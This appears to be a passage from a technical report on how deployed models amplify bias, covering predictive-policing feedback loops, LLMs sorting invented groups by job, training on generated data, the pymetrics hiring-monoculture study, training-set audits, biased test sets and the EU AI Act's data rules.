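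The direction of the skew can depend on the task and the language. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared models with surveys in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about which sex people associate with 22 jobs and household roles. The models' answers to direct questions roughly matched the survey answers. The media content they generated in local languages included more men than the survey answers implied, close to the 75% share that studies have found in film and television. Because the study compared this content with surveys and not with the training text, the extra men could be an accurate copy of the scripts and stories in the models' training data. This skew and the excess of women in OLMo 3's stories each arise within a single model, whereas *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures how unfairness grows over repeated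 training on generated text.

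## How a deployed model enlarges bias

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions or outputs shape the data that it or a later model learns from. For example, a language model trained on text that earlier models generated can pick up their biases. A loop also forms when a model's output determines which cases people observe, such as when it sends police to one district instead of another. A deployed model can also enlarge bias without further training. If many employers buy their screening tool from one vendor, the tool may misjudge the same applicant at every firm.

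### Police records that follow the police

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. The officers then find crimes where they patrol, and these crimes enter the records. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac simulated this process in Oakland, California. They used public health data to estimate where people took illegal drugs, and gave the city's records of drug crime to PredPol, a commercial program. In PredPol, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in its area. The program doesn't use race. Estimated drug use was similar among Black and White residents, but the program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that the extra patrols would have discovered, the predictions moved further from the estimated drug use, and the program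 kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an urn. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police force draws a ball, puts it back, and sends its only officer to the matching district. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate, and each crime found adds a ball of the same colour to the urn.

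Suppose the true rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and each district starts with ten records. If patrols matched crime, B would get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. On the first day the officer is equally likely to go to either district, so the chance of a new record is 5% for A and 5.5% for B. The first new record therefore comes from B with probability 5.5/10.5, or 52.4%, which matches B's share of crime.

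Suppose it does come from B, which now has 11 of the 21 records. The next new record comes from B with probability

(11 × 11%) / (11 × 11% + 10 × 10%) = 54.8%.

This is too high because the difference in crime now affects the records twice, through what the officer finds on each visit and through the number of visits. In general, the odds that the next record comes from B are 1.1 times B's odds in the existing records.

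| B's share of the records | Chance that the next record comes from B | The same chance after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 81.5% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

At every level, the chance in the middle column exceeds the current share, so the share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B with probability 1, even if A starts with more records.

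That result describes the very long run. If both districts gained records exactly at their expected rates, B's share would reach 60% after about 1,400 records and 75% only after more than two million. Until then, luck in the early records can matter more than the difference in crime. When the true rates are equal, the urn settles on a random share that depends on the starting records, and later records do not correct it. If each district starts with ten records, B's share typically ends about 11 percentage points from 50%. A system that discards old records can drift sooner, because its files stay small and each new record counts for more.

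In the Oakland data, the district with the most drug crime had 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen district had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated daily incidents of drug use were 3.69 and 2.36, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. Allocating patrols in proportion to these estimates would have put 61% of the police in the first district, but in 1,000-day simulations of the urn model, all of them ended up there.

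Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first district about 66% of the police, which is much closer to 61% but still too high.

They correct this by discarding some of the discoveries. If the force sends its officer to A 90% of the time, it keeps a crime discovered in A with probability 10% and one discovered in B with probability 90%. The chance of a new record on a given day is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the crime rate in A, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the crime rate in B, so the new records reflect only the crime rates. Giving each discovery a weight that shrinks as patrols increase has the same effect without throwing data away, and survey statisticians have long used such weights for people who had unequal chances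 of entering a sample. The loop depends on counting discoveries. If the force instead recorded the share of its patrols that found a crime, it would see about 10% in A and 11% in B, as long as it kept visiting both.

Ensign and colleagues also filtered the records before giving them to PredPol. They did not change the program, but its predictions then fluctuated around the right shares. Without the filter, the predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not settle on the right shares.

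The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate in every district. If officers in one district record minor offences that their colleagues elsewhere ignore, the corrected urn reflects the difference in recording habits. The studies also rely on simulations that use estimates of drug use in place of actual crime. They show how a feedback loop can grow unchecked, but they do not measure how far this has happened in a real police force.

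### Language models that sort equal groups by job

The urn with equal crime rates shows that a loop can create a difference between identical groups. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and Chicago found that language models do this when they hire. They had models play a hiring consultant in an invented town whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. There are 20 jobs of four types, ranging from lawyer to dishwasher. In each of 40 rounds, one job opens and one person from each village applies. The model chooses one applicant, learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. In the main version, every applicant has a 90% chance of success, whatever their village.

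The models came to reserve different types of job for different villages, even though the villages were invented and the models could not have learned stereotypes about them from their training text. This tendency was stronger in the models than in people who played the same game, and generally stronger in newer and larger models than in older and smaller ones.

Suppose the model happens to choose a Tufa applicant for the first opening for a lawyer. If the hire succeeds, as nine in ten do, a model that repeats what has worked will choose Tufa again for the next legal job, and so never collects evidence that the other villages produce equally good lawyers. Psychologists call this too little exploration. It doesn't lower the model's score, because all the villages are equally able and any way of choosing earns an average of 0.9 points per round, so an employer who judged the model only by the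 success of its hires would see nothing wrong.

This bias can develop without biased starting data. The first few outcomes are a small random sample, and after that the model's choices determine which outcomes it sees. The record of earlier rounds is part of the text the model reads before each decision, so its behavior can change while its internal numbers stay the same. Wu and colleagues compared repeated runs of their experiments and concluded that the associations formed within each run and did not reflect a fixed belief about a group.

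The researchers' attempts to prevent the sorting support this explanation. When they cut the chance of success to an artificial 10%, most hires failed, and GPT-4o spread the jobs almost as evenly as random hiring would. But when they used GPT-4o's own estimates of the share of people who could do each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%, much of the sorting returned.

More information about the candidates also helped if it seemed relevant. In a version about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the average score on the researchers' index of sorting by 0.70. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Some models kept relying on ethnicity even when given people's age and education.

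Asking a model to be fair helped only in some cases. A bonus for variety was far more effective. It was worth

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same village for that type of job).

Hiring only from Tufa for ten openings of one type would earn a total bonus of 2.9, while rotating among the villages would earn 6.7. With this incentive, almost every model spread the jobs more evenly than random hiring would, though Gemini remained biased. The bonus doesn't reduce the number of successful hires here because the groups are equally able. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing variety can reduce it if success rates differ, for example because of education.

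### Training on a model's own outputs

In the hiring game and the police simulations, the outcomes still came from the world, and the model influenced only which ones were recorded. Generated data remove that check because a model produces the label or the text. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied what happens when developers collect such data from the web along with human work and train the next model on both.

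Suppose people give group A positive labels 20 percentage points more often than group B, and every model adds 5 points to the gap in its training data. The first model, trained only on people's labels, produces a gap of 25 points. If half of each new training set comes from people and half from the previous model, the second model learns from an average gap of 22.5 points and produces one of 27.5. The table continues the calculation for other mixes.

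| Share of labels from the previous model | First model | Second model | Third model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 30 |
| 90% | 25 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 70 |
| 100% | 25 | 30 | 35 | Grows as far as it can |

The long-run figures follow a simple formula. If each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the model, and each model enlarges the gap by δ, then

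final gap = gap in people's labels + δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a bound of this form for a system in which all the data accumulate. The loop is therefore stable when δ is small or when people keep contributing a good share of the data, although a stable loop still preserves whatever bias people put into the data. A model whose outputs resemble random draws from its training data, like the earlier lottery among job applicants, tends to have a smaller δ than one that always gives the most likely answer. In experiments on classifying images, identifying who does what in a picture, and generating text, the models whose outputs were more like random draws were more stable.

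Random sampling can also eliminate small groups when datasets are limited. Suppose 2 of 100 training pictures of mechanics show women, and a generator that has learned this exact share produces the next 100 pictures. With probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, none of them will show a woman. A model that learns only from those pictures then has no examples of female mechanics to learn from. The average share over many such experiments stays at 2%, but every loss is permanent, so small groups are the first to disappear.

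In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied what happens over many generations of models when classifiers learn from earlier classifiers' labels and when generators supply the examples themselves. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline, even when the original dataset was unbiased. Choosing representative batches of examples during training reduced the harm.

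Many researchers have since argued that the worst forecasts assume an unrealistic procedure, in which each generation throws away the human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that the error stays within a limit if generated data are added to the original data instead of replacing them. This is reassuring about random errors, which partly cancel as the data grow, but less so about errors that are always in the same direction. In the example above, suppose developers start with one batch of human labels and add an equally large batch of the latest model's labels in every round. After ten rounds, the gap in the data would be about 30 points, compared with 70 if each new batch replaced the old data. Keeping the old data slows the growth a great deal, but the gap keeps growing as long as each model adds 5 points.

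Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *Bias Amplification* that GPT-2, an early language model, became more politically slanted when they repeatedly trained it on its own continuations of news articles. The slant grew even when they took measures that kept the model's general quality from declining. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and developers now select generated data far more carefully, so the speed of this change is poor evidence of how fast bias would grow in newer systems. But the result suggests that developers cannot infer from good general performance that a bias has stayed the same.

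### People who absorb a model's bias

Even if a developer excludes every generated example, a model's bias can still return to the training data, because people who use the model may come to share its bias and then produce the next human data. Glickman and Sharot (2025) tested this with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In one experiment, people briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether the expressions were on average more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. Other participants then made the same judgements, saw the network's answers, and became more likely to choose "sad" themselves. Exchanging answers with other people had a much weaker effect. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference to both the network's stronger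 bias and the way people regard advice from an AI system. The participants often underestimated how much the network had influenced them.

Researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of financial managers mostly showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

These experiments followed a bias from people to a model and back to people, over short sessions. They do not show whether the bias lasts for months or persists when people meet real financial managers. The model's influence is not harmful in itself, since people who worked with an accurate system became more accurate. But the results weaken the assumption that fresh human labels are independent of the model. The earlier calculation relied on this assumption when it kept the gap in people's labels at 20 points in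 every round. If people who use the model move towards its answers, the gap in their labels grows, and so does the long-run gap.

### One vendor's tool at 156 employers

Employers who share a vendor can reject the same people even if no model is ever retrained. Until 2026, the evidence for this came mainly from theory and benchmark datasets. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the vendor pymetrics, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

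Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics has at least 50 current employees in the role play the games, then trains a model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5, about 58% of applicants for the average position. The employer makes the final decision, but positions attract 2,404 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues assume the employer usually doesn't look at applicants who weren't recommended before rejecting them.

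The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, comparing each group with the group the model recommended most often. They counted a failure as an adverse impact only if the difference was also statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. They included a group at a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
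|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 4 of 877 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

If every group applying to the positions with an adverse impact had been recommended at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates would have gone forward. The 26% in the paper is a share of Black candidates' applications, although Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes it as a share of Black applicants. A higher share of Black applicants, 31%, applied to at least one position with an adverse impact.

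The pooled figures don't show the problem. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for White applicants, which is above four fifths, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had reached the same result. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out when the figures are combined.

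Pooling can also hide a gap by diluting it. Suppose nine jobs each have a 60% recommendation rate for both groups, and a tenth has a rate of 60% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants. With equal numbers of applicants for each job, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a gap of only 3 points. Dilution seems to explain much of the result here, because only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. The 11,513 missing recommendations are about 7% of all applications from Black candidates. Adding them would raise the pooled rate for Black candidates from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the rate for White applicants, so the 82 positions account for the entire pooled gap.

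US guidelines assess each job separately, which supports the analysis by position. An applicant for a finance job does not benefit from a model that passes many applicants for warehouse work. The true number of affected positions may be higher, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race and many positions had too few applicants who did. Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

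### People rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also found that the models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of people who applied to ten from all ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own comparison, which accounts for each position's rejection rate, also shows significantly more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. The 4% figure is based on only 522 people, because few applied to exactly ten positions.

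One reason for the overlap is that some employers used the same model. In the study, 42 models served more than one employer. A more common reason is that an applicant's game results remain valid for 330 days, so one poor session can count against them in applications for almost a year. Different models that reward similar play will then reject the same people.

When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people apply only for jobs that suit them. Among positions with overlapping pools of applicants, a person would need about 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

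It is less clear that the shared vendor caused the excess. Separate, careful employers would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally attractive, which removed the differences in quality that would make separate employers agree, so the comparison cannot show how often real applicants would be rejected everywhere without a shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this limits the finding about repeated rejection, though not the one about adverse impact.

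*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier study from the same group, gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. It tested whether systems that share parts fail the same people more often. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Building systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. Suppose 90 firms each hire the highest-ranked candidate still available from a pool of 100. If all the firms use one ranking, the bottom ten candidates get no job. If each firm has its own ranking, ten people still get no job, and they may include someone whom every firm ranked second. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many different algorithms are, but separate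 algorithms can also exclude the group's members in other ways.

The argument is sound where firms fill a fixed number of posts by moving down a list. It applies less well to a screening tool with a fixed cut-off, because a firm that gets 2,404 applications has no need to reconsider applicants below the cut-off. A shared tool can also wrongly reject the same people repeatedly, whereas random errors by separate firms would be spread across applicants.

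### What could have caused the racial gaps

The pymetrics records contain the models' scores, the applicants' game results, and the recommendations, but no information about who the employees in the training sets were. In Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, co-author Sarah Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence, but offers two guesses. The first is that behaviour in the games may act as a proxy for race. For example, one game rewards players for inflating balloons without bursting them, and people who have been poor may approach such risks differently. The second is that the employees whose play the models imitate may not be very diverse.

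Both guesses fit the way pymetrics builds its models. A positive label means a person already works in the role, so it reflects the employer's past hiring as well as any talent for the job. If 45 of 50 employees come from one group and that group tends to play more cautiously, a model can learn to score caution highly even if cautious people are no better at the work. But the gap might also arise with a perfectly diverse set of employees, if the traits that distinguish them are more common in some groups of applicants than in others. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the make-up of each training set and, ideally, retraining the models on a different selection of employees.

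Pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from every model before a client uses it, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected in this way. The gaps still appeared among real applicants, which makes their cause harder to guess. They may have appeared because the people who apply for a particular job differ from those on whom Pymetrics checked the model, but the study does not test this.

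Employers could supply some of the missing evidence. Bana advises them to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage regardless of score and see how they perform. Employers would then have outcomes for people the tool would have rejected, which neither their records nor the vendor's now contain.

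## How to test a training set before deployment

Letting random applicants through the first stage, as Bana advises, yields evidence only once a tool is in use. An employer can find many faults earlier by auditing the training set, which means comparing it with the data it ought to contain. In six steps, the employer states the purpose and the reference distribution, compares group shares with that distribution, compares label rates, has a sample relabeled independently, looks for proxies, and trains a trial model and tests it by group.

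### Purpose, group shares and label rates

The employer begins by writing down what decision the model will support, which people it will assess and what the label is supposed to measure. This can expose a fault before anyone counts the records. For example, a hospital that writes "find the sickest patients" next to "label: cost of care" can see that the two differ. The employer also writes down the reference distribution, which is its own version of the fair distribution P. An employer that chooses the reference after seeing the results can make almost any dataset pass, and none of the later steps can show that the reference itself is unjust.

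The next step is to compare each group's share of the data with its share in the reference. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes measuring the gap as the advantaged group's share minus the disadvantaged group's. The gap is 20 percentage points in the fair applicant table and 87.5 points when group B shrinks to 40 people. The 20-point gap is not a fault, because the reference has the same gap. The employer also has to rule out chance. In the data with 100 missing applicants, group B makes up 33% of 900 records instead of 40%. A random sample of that size typically misses the true share by only 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

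This comparison cannot detect whether the people sampled from a group are unrepresentative of it. If the firm found all 400 of its group B applicants through one badly funded college, the group shares could still be perfect. Comparing features within each group, such as the share of high scorers, catches some of these cases. A failed check is weak evidence of harm, since removing people at random changed little in most of the experiments described earlier.

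Comparing label rates reveals gaps between groups but not their causes. Group B's rate is 30% if the manager mislabels 80 people and 33% if 100 suitable people are missing, but either rate could also come from accurate records of a group with a smaller share of suitable people. The rates can also match when the labels are biased. If 70% of group B were suitable and the manager labeled two sevenths of those suitable people unsuitable, both groups would have a rate of 50%.

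### Relabelling a sample

To find out whether the labels are wrong, the employer needs independent assessors to re-rate a random sample of each group's positive and negative records, without seeing the manager's ratings or, where possible, the applicant's group. In the data with 80 mislabelled people, group B has 280 negative records. If the assessors re-rate 100 of these correctly, they will overturn about 29, usually between 22 and 36. They will overturn none of group A's. Scaling group B's result up to all 280 records gives an estimate of about 80 wrong labels, or 40% of the group's suitable applicants.

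The method fails if the assessors share the manager's prejudice. Annotators who misread a dialect, for example, may all misread it in the same way. Checking the labels against a different kind of measurement is safer, such as comparing a label based on cost with a count of chronic illnesses. Assessors also cannot supply an outcome that never happened, such as the job performance of someone the firm rejected.

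Relabelling is expensive, so Ceccon and colleagues propose detecting label bias from the dataset alone. They train a model and check how often it ranks a positive case above a negative one, both within each group and across groups. Their measure, the separation difference, averages the advantaged group's lead in the within-group and cross-group comparisons. It is 0 for the fair applicant data. On the mislabelled data, a model that can infer the group ranks positives from group A above negatives from group B 90% of the time, but positives from group B above negatives from group A only 56% of the time. The within-group rates also differ slightly, and the measure comes to about 0.2.

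When Ceccon and colleagues added label bias to real datasets, the separation difference responded as intended. But if the manager's labels were right, and group B's high scorers really had a 45% chance of being suitable, the data and the separation difference would be the same as if the labels were biased. No statistic computed only from a dataset can distinguish two explanations that predict the same dataset, so a high separation difference is a reason to relabel a sample but can't replace relabeling.

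### Looking for proxies

To look for proxies, the employer trains a model to predict each person's group from the other features. The model's AUC, the measure used earlier for X-ray diagnosis, is 0.5 if the features contain no information about the group and 1 if they separate the groups perfectly. In the earlier example, where 80% of group B and 4% of group A live in one district, a model that uses only whether a person lives there has an AUC of 0.88.

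Ceccon and colleagues measured this for their eight prediction tasks. They also changed every positive label in the disadvantaged group's training data to negative and compared the gaps in true positive rates before and after.

| Prediction task and groups compared | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with all positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 48 points |
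| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 63 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 0.98 | 33 | 67 |
| Income, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 28 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 25 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 9 |

If the features reveal who belongs to the mislabeled group, the model can apply the false labels to that group alone. Otherwise, the false labels affect its predictions for everyone. In the employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too, so the small gap between the groups does not mean the labels did no harm.

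A training set can contain a strong proxy without being faulty. A model can predict a patient's sex from X-rays almost perfectly, yet the gap with the original labels was one point. The search can miss proxies if the model that predicts the group is too simple, so a low AUC is less conclusive than a high one.

### The trial model and the bias it shares with its test

In the last step, the employer trains a trial model on part of the data and runs it on the rest. It then compares acceptance and error rates by group, separately for each job, because pooled figures can hide gaps. This comparison can detect faults that appear only in training, such as amplification or a model too simple for the smaller group. The test data must include enough people from each group to measure these rates accurately. With 20 suitable members of group B, a measured true positive rate of 60% could easily be 20 points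 off. Reducing that margin to five points requires about 370 suitable members.

The main difficulty is that the test data usually come from the same files as the training data. Suppose the trial model reproduces the manager's labels exactly. Measured against those labels on the held-back records, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups. But measured against the fair labels, it accepts only 120 of group B's 200 suitable applicants, or 60%.

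A model that accepted exactly the suitable people would look worse. The test would count 80 of group B's 280 recorded negatives as wrongly accepted, a false positive rate of 29%, compared with 0% in group A. The relabelled sample is therefore a better test set than the held-back records, although it still leaves out anyone missing from the files.

### How far a biased test set misleads

In experiments published in March 2026, Legast and colleagues studied how biased test data distort the evaluation of models. They needed data with fair labels, so they chose student records in which men and women had similar results and treated those records as accurately representing a fair world. One dataset covered 649 students of Portuguese, with a pass rate 5.7 percentage points lower for boys than for girls. A balanced version left out enough girls who had passed to give both groups the same size and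 pass rate. Two larger datasets came from online courses at the Open University, one in science with 7,040 students and one in social science with 7,632, and had gaps of about 2.5 points. Men did slightly worse in all the unbalanced datasets, so the researchers treated them as the disadvantaged group.

They then distorted the data in four ways, each at a range of intensities:

- **Label bias** lowered every man's grade before the pass mark was applied. If grades run from 0 to 20, an intensity of 0.3 takes off three points, so a boy with 12 drops to 9 and fails. They also added some random noise.
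- **Random selection** removed men regardless of their results.
- **Self-selection** removed mainly men with low scores, as when weaker candidates from one group do not apply for a job.
- **Malicious selection** removed men who had passed and women who had failed.

Legast and colleagues trained neural networks, decision trees and random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees) on the distorted data, with and without eight remedies for bias. They scored each model on both the distorted and original versions of its test set.

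| Measure | Distorted by label bias? | Distorted by selection bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Inequality of outcomes among individuals | Yes, always looks too fair | Yes |
| Statistical parity | No | Yes |
| Consistent treatment of similar people | No | Yes, but less |

Label bias affects only the fairness measures that use labels, while selection bias affects all of them because it changes who is in the test set. The largest errors from selection bias were still smaller than those from label bias. The direction of the error depends on who is missing. After self-selection, the remaining men are unusually able, so a model's acceptance rates look more equal than they would be for the whole population. After malicious selection, too few able men remain, so the rates look less equal than they would be for the whole population.

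The damage to ordinary models, measured on the original data, followed a different pattern. Label bias severely harmed accuracy, fairness between groups and the consistent treatment of similar people. In the social science course, where only 12% of students were men, label bias barely changed the overall figures, but the harm was visible in comparisons between groups. Random selection had almost no effect beyond making the training set smaller. It did somewhat more damage in the small Portuguese dataset, where the groups' pass rates already differed.

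Self-selection had a negligible effect in the large datasets, and so did malicious selection, except at extreme intensities. Both became harmful when Legast and colleagues removed the most informative features, leaving nine of 17. A model with good features can learn what predicts a pass even from an unrepresentative group of men, but a model with poor features relies more on sex. Self-selection also reduced fairness in the small datasets. Legast and colleagues conclude that selection bias is a bigger problem for evaluating models than for training them.

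They also trained models on data without any men. Under malicious selection, this prevented discrimination between the groups, and in the large datasets with good features it reduced accuracy only slightly, except at extreme intensities. The result supports Ceccon and colleagues' advice to save scarce, reliable data on a disadvantaged group for testing, as long as the data on the other group are good.

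### Remedies that only look good

A developer who chooses a remedy by its results on a biased test set can pick the wrong one. The clearest examples come from the science course. *Massaging* changes the training labels of borderline cases until both groups have the same rate of positive labels. *Reject-option classification* changes a finished model's least confident decisions, in men's favour and against women, to improve a chosen fairness measure. *Equalized-odds post-processing* adjusts a finished model's decisions to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

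| Bias in the data | Remedy | Result on the biased test set | Result on the fair test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Massaging, deleting sex, or equalized-odds post-processing | Good | Large loss of accuracy |
| Label bias | Reject option, aiming at statistical parity or equal opportunity | Poor | Best of all the remedies |
| Malicious selection | Massaging, or reject option aiming at statistical parity | Closer to parity | Unfair to women |
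| Malicious selection | Reweighing or deleting sex | Less accurate, no closer to parity | Fairer and more accurate |

Deleting the group attribute helped in the earlier example of mislabelled applicants because most of the labels came from group A and were correct. In the science course, 82% of students were men, so the penalty distorted most of the grades that a model ignoring sex learned from. Remedies that aim at equal rates overcorrect under malicious selection, as they did in Wick and colleagues' simulations, because the biased data contain too few men who deserve to pass.

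Legast and colleagues found some patterns, for example that under selection bias the best remedies barely changed the ordinary model's scores on the biased test set. But they conclude that developers cannot reliably work out a model's true performance from biased measurements. This conclusion also casts doubt on earlier research, because most comparisons of remedies have used biased data for both training and testing.

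These verdicts all assume that the original data are fair, meaning that the students are representative and each has the grade they deserve. Similar pass rates do not prove this, just as a rate of 50% in both groups did not prove the manager's ratings fair when 70% of group B were suitable. Legast and colleagues acknowledge that real records may contain bias, but reasonably defend their comparisons by arguing that the experiments still show how a known distortion affects a given dataset. The results are less certain for groups whose fair rates differ, and for data with several distortions at once, which the experiments did not cover.

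### Datasheets and purpose-built test sets

An audit is much easier if the people who made a dataset recorded how they did it. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document modelled on the data sheets for electronic components. It would explain why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. A datasheet for the employer's records would state that one manager made all the ratings and that the firm deleted applications without a test score. It would mention the manager's prejudice only if the datasheet's author knew about it.

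Many developers now publish something similar, but often leave parts out. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, where warnings about bias belong, had the least text.

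Ceccon and colleagues note that most documentation schemes are also qualitative, and propose adding a "data bias profile" with numbers for group shares, separation and proxies. They describe the profile as a proof of concept. Its figure for label bias has the weakness described above, and the profile would be more useful if it also reported how many labels independent assessors had overturned.

When existing records cannot provide a trustworthy test, developers can build a separate test set. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people consented to this use of their pictures and can withdraw them. They also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess. The benchmark includes details of each picture and person that can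 help explain errors. For example, some systems were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and the researchers traced part of the difference to their hairstyles varying more.

FHIBE tests a model rather than its training set, so a gap in the results doesn't show what caused it. It is also small, with about 24 people per country on average, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Its approach works because people mostly agree on the correct answers, such as where a face is in a picture, but a hiring tool has no such answers. The closest equivalent is a dataset with two sets of labels, one fair and one biased, and Legast and colleagues report that such datasets are still very scarce.

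### What European law requires

In the European Union, parts of this audit will become compulsory. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. The text in the European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data that developers use for training, for validation (comparing and tuning models) and for testing. It requires them to manage these data in a way that suits the system's purpose, which includes:

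- recording where the data came from, why anyone first collected personal data, and how the developer labelled and cleaned them
- stating assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent
- assessing whether enough suitable data are available, and identifying gaps
- examining the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, particularly where a system's outputs influence its future inputs
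- taking appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant to the system's purpose and representative enough for it, with as few errors and gaps as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and take account of where and in what setting it will be used. Several datasets can meet these standards together. If a high-risk system involves no training, the standards apply only to its test data.

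The duty to state assumptions comes closest to requiring a reference distribution, and could reveal that a system meant to find sick people uses a label such as cost. But Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap between groups, or require test labels from an independent source. An employer could therefore test its system on some of the manager's ratings held back from training, find equal error rates across groups and believe that it had complied. Whether a regulator would agree depends on how it interprets the duties to examine bias and avoid errors. The technical standards that were supposed to settle such details are late.

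An audit by race or religion also requires data that European privacy law specially protects. These "special categories" include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The extension allows them to look for bias but does not require them to.

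The permission is exceptional and applies only where using the data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The organisation must secure the data, replace names with codes or take similar precautions, restrict and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect the people the data describes, but they could make it difficult for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis, or for the organisation to do so after retraining the model.

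The regulation also confirms that the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, are delayed from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, and attributes the delay to a lack of standards and national authorities. Article 4a already applies, so developers can use sensitive data to prepare before the duties begin.

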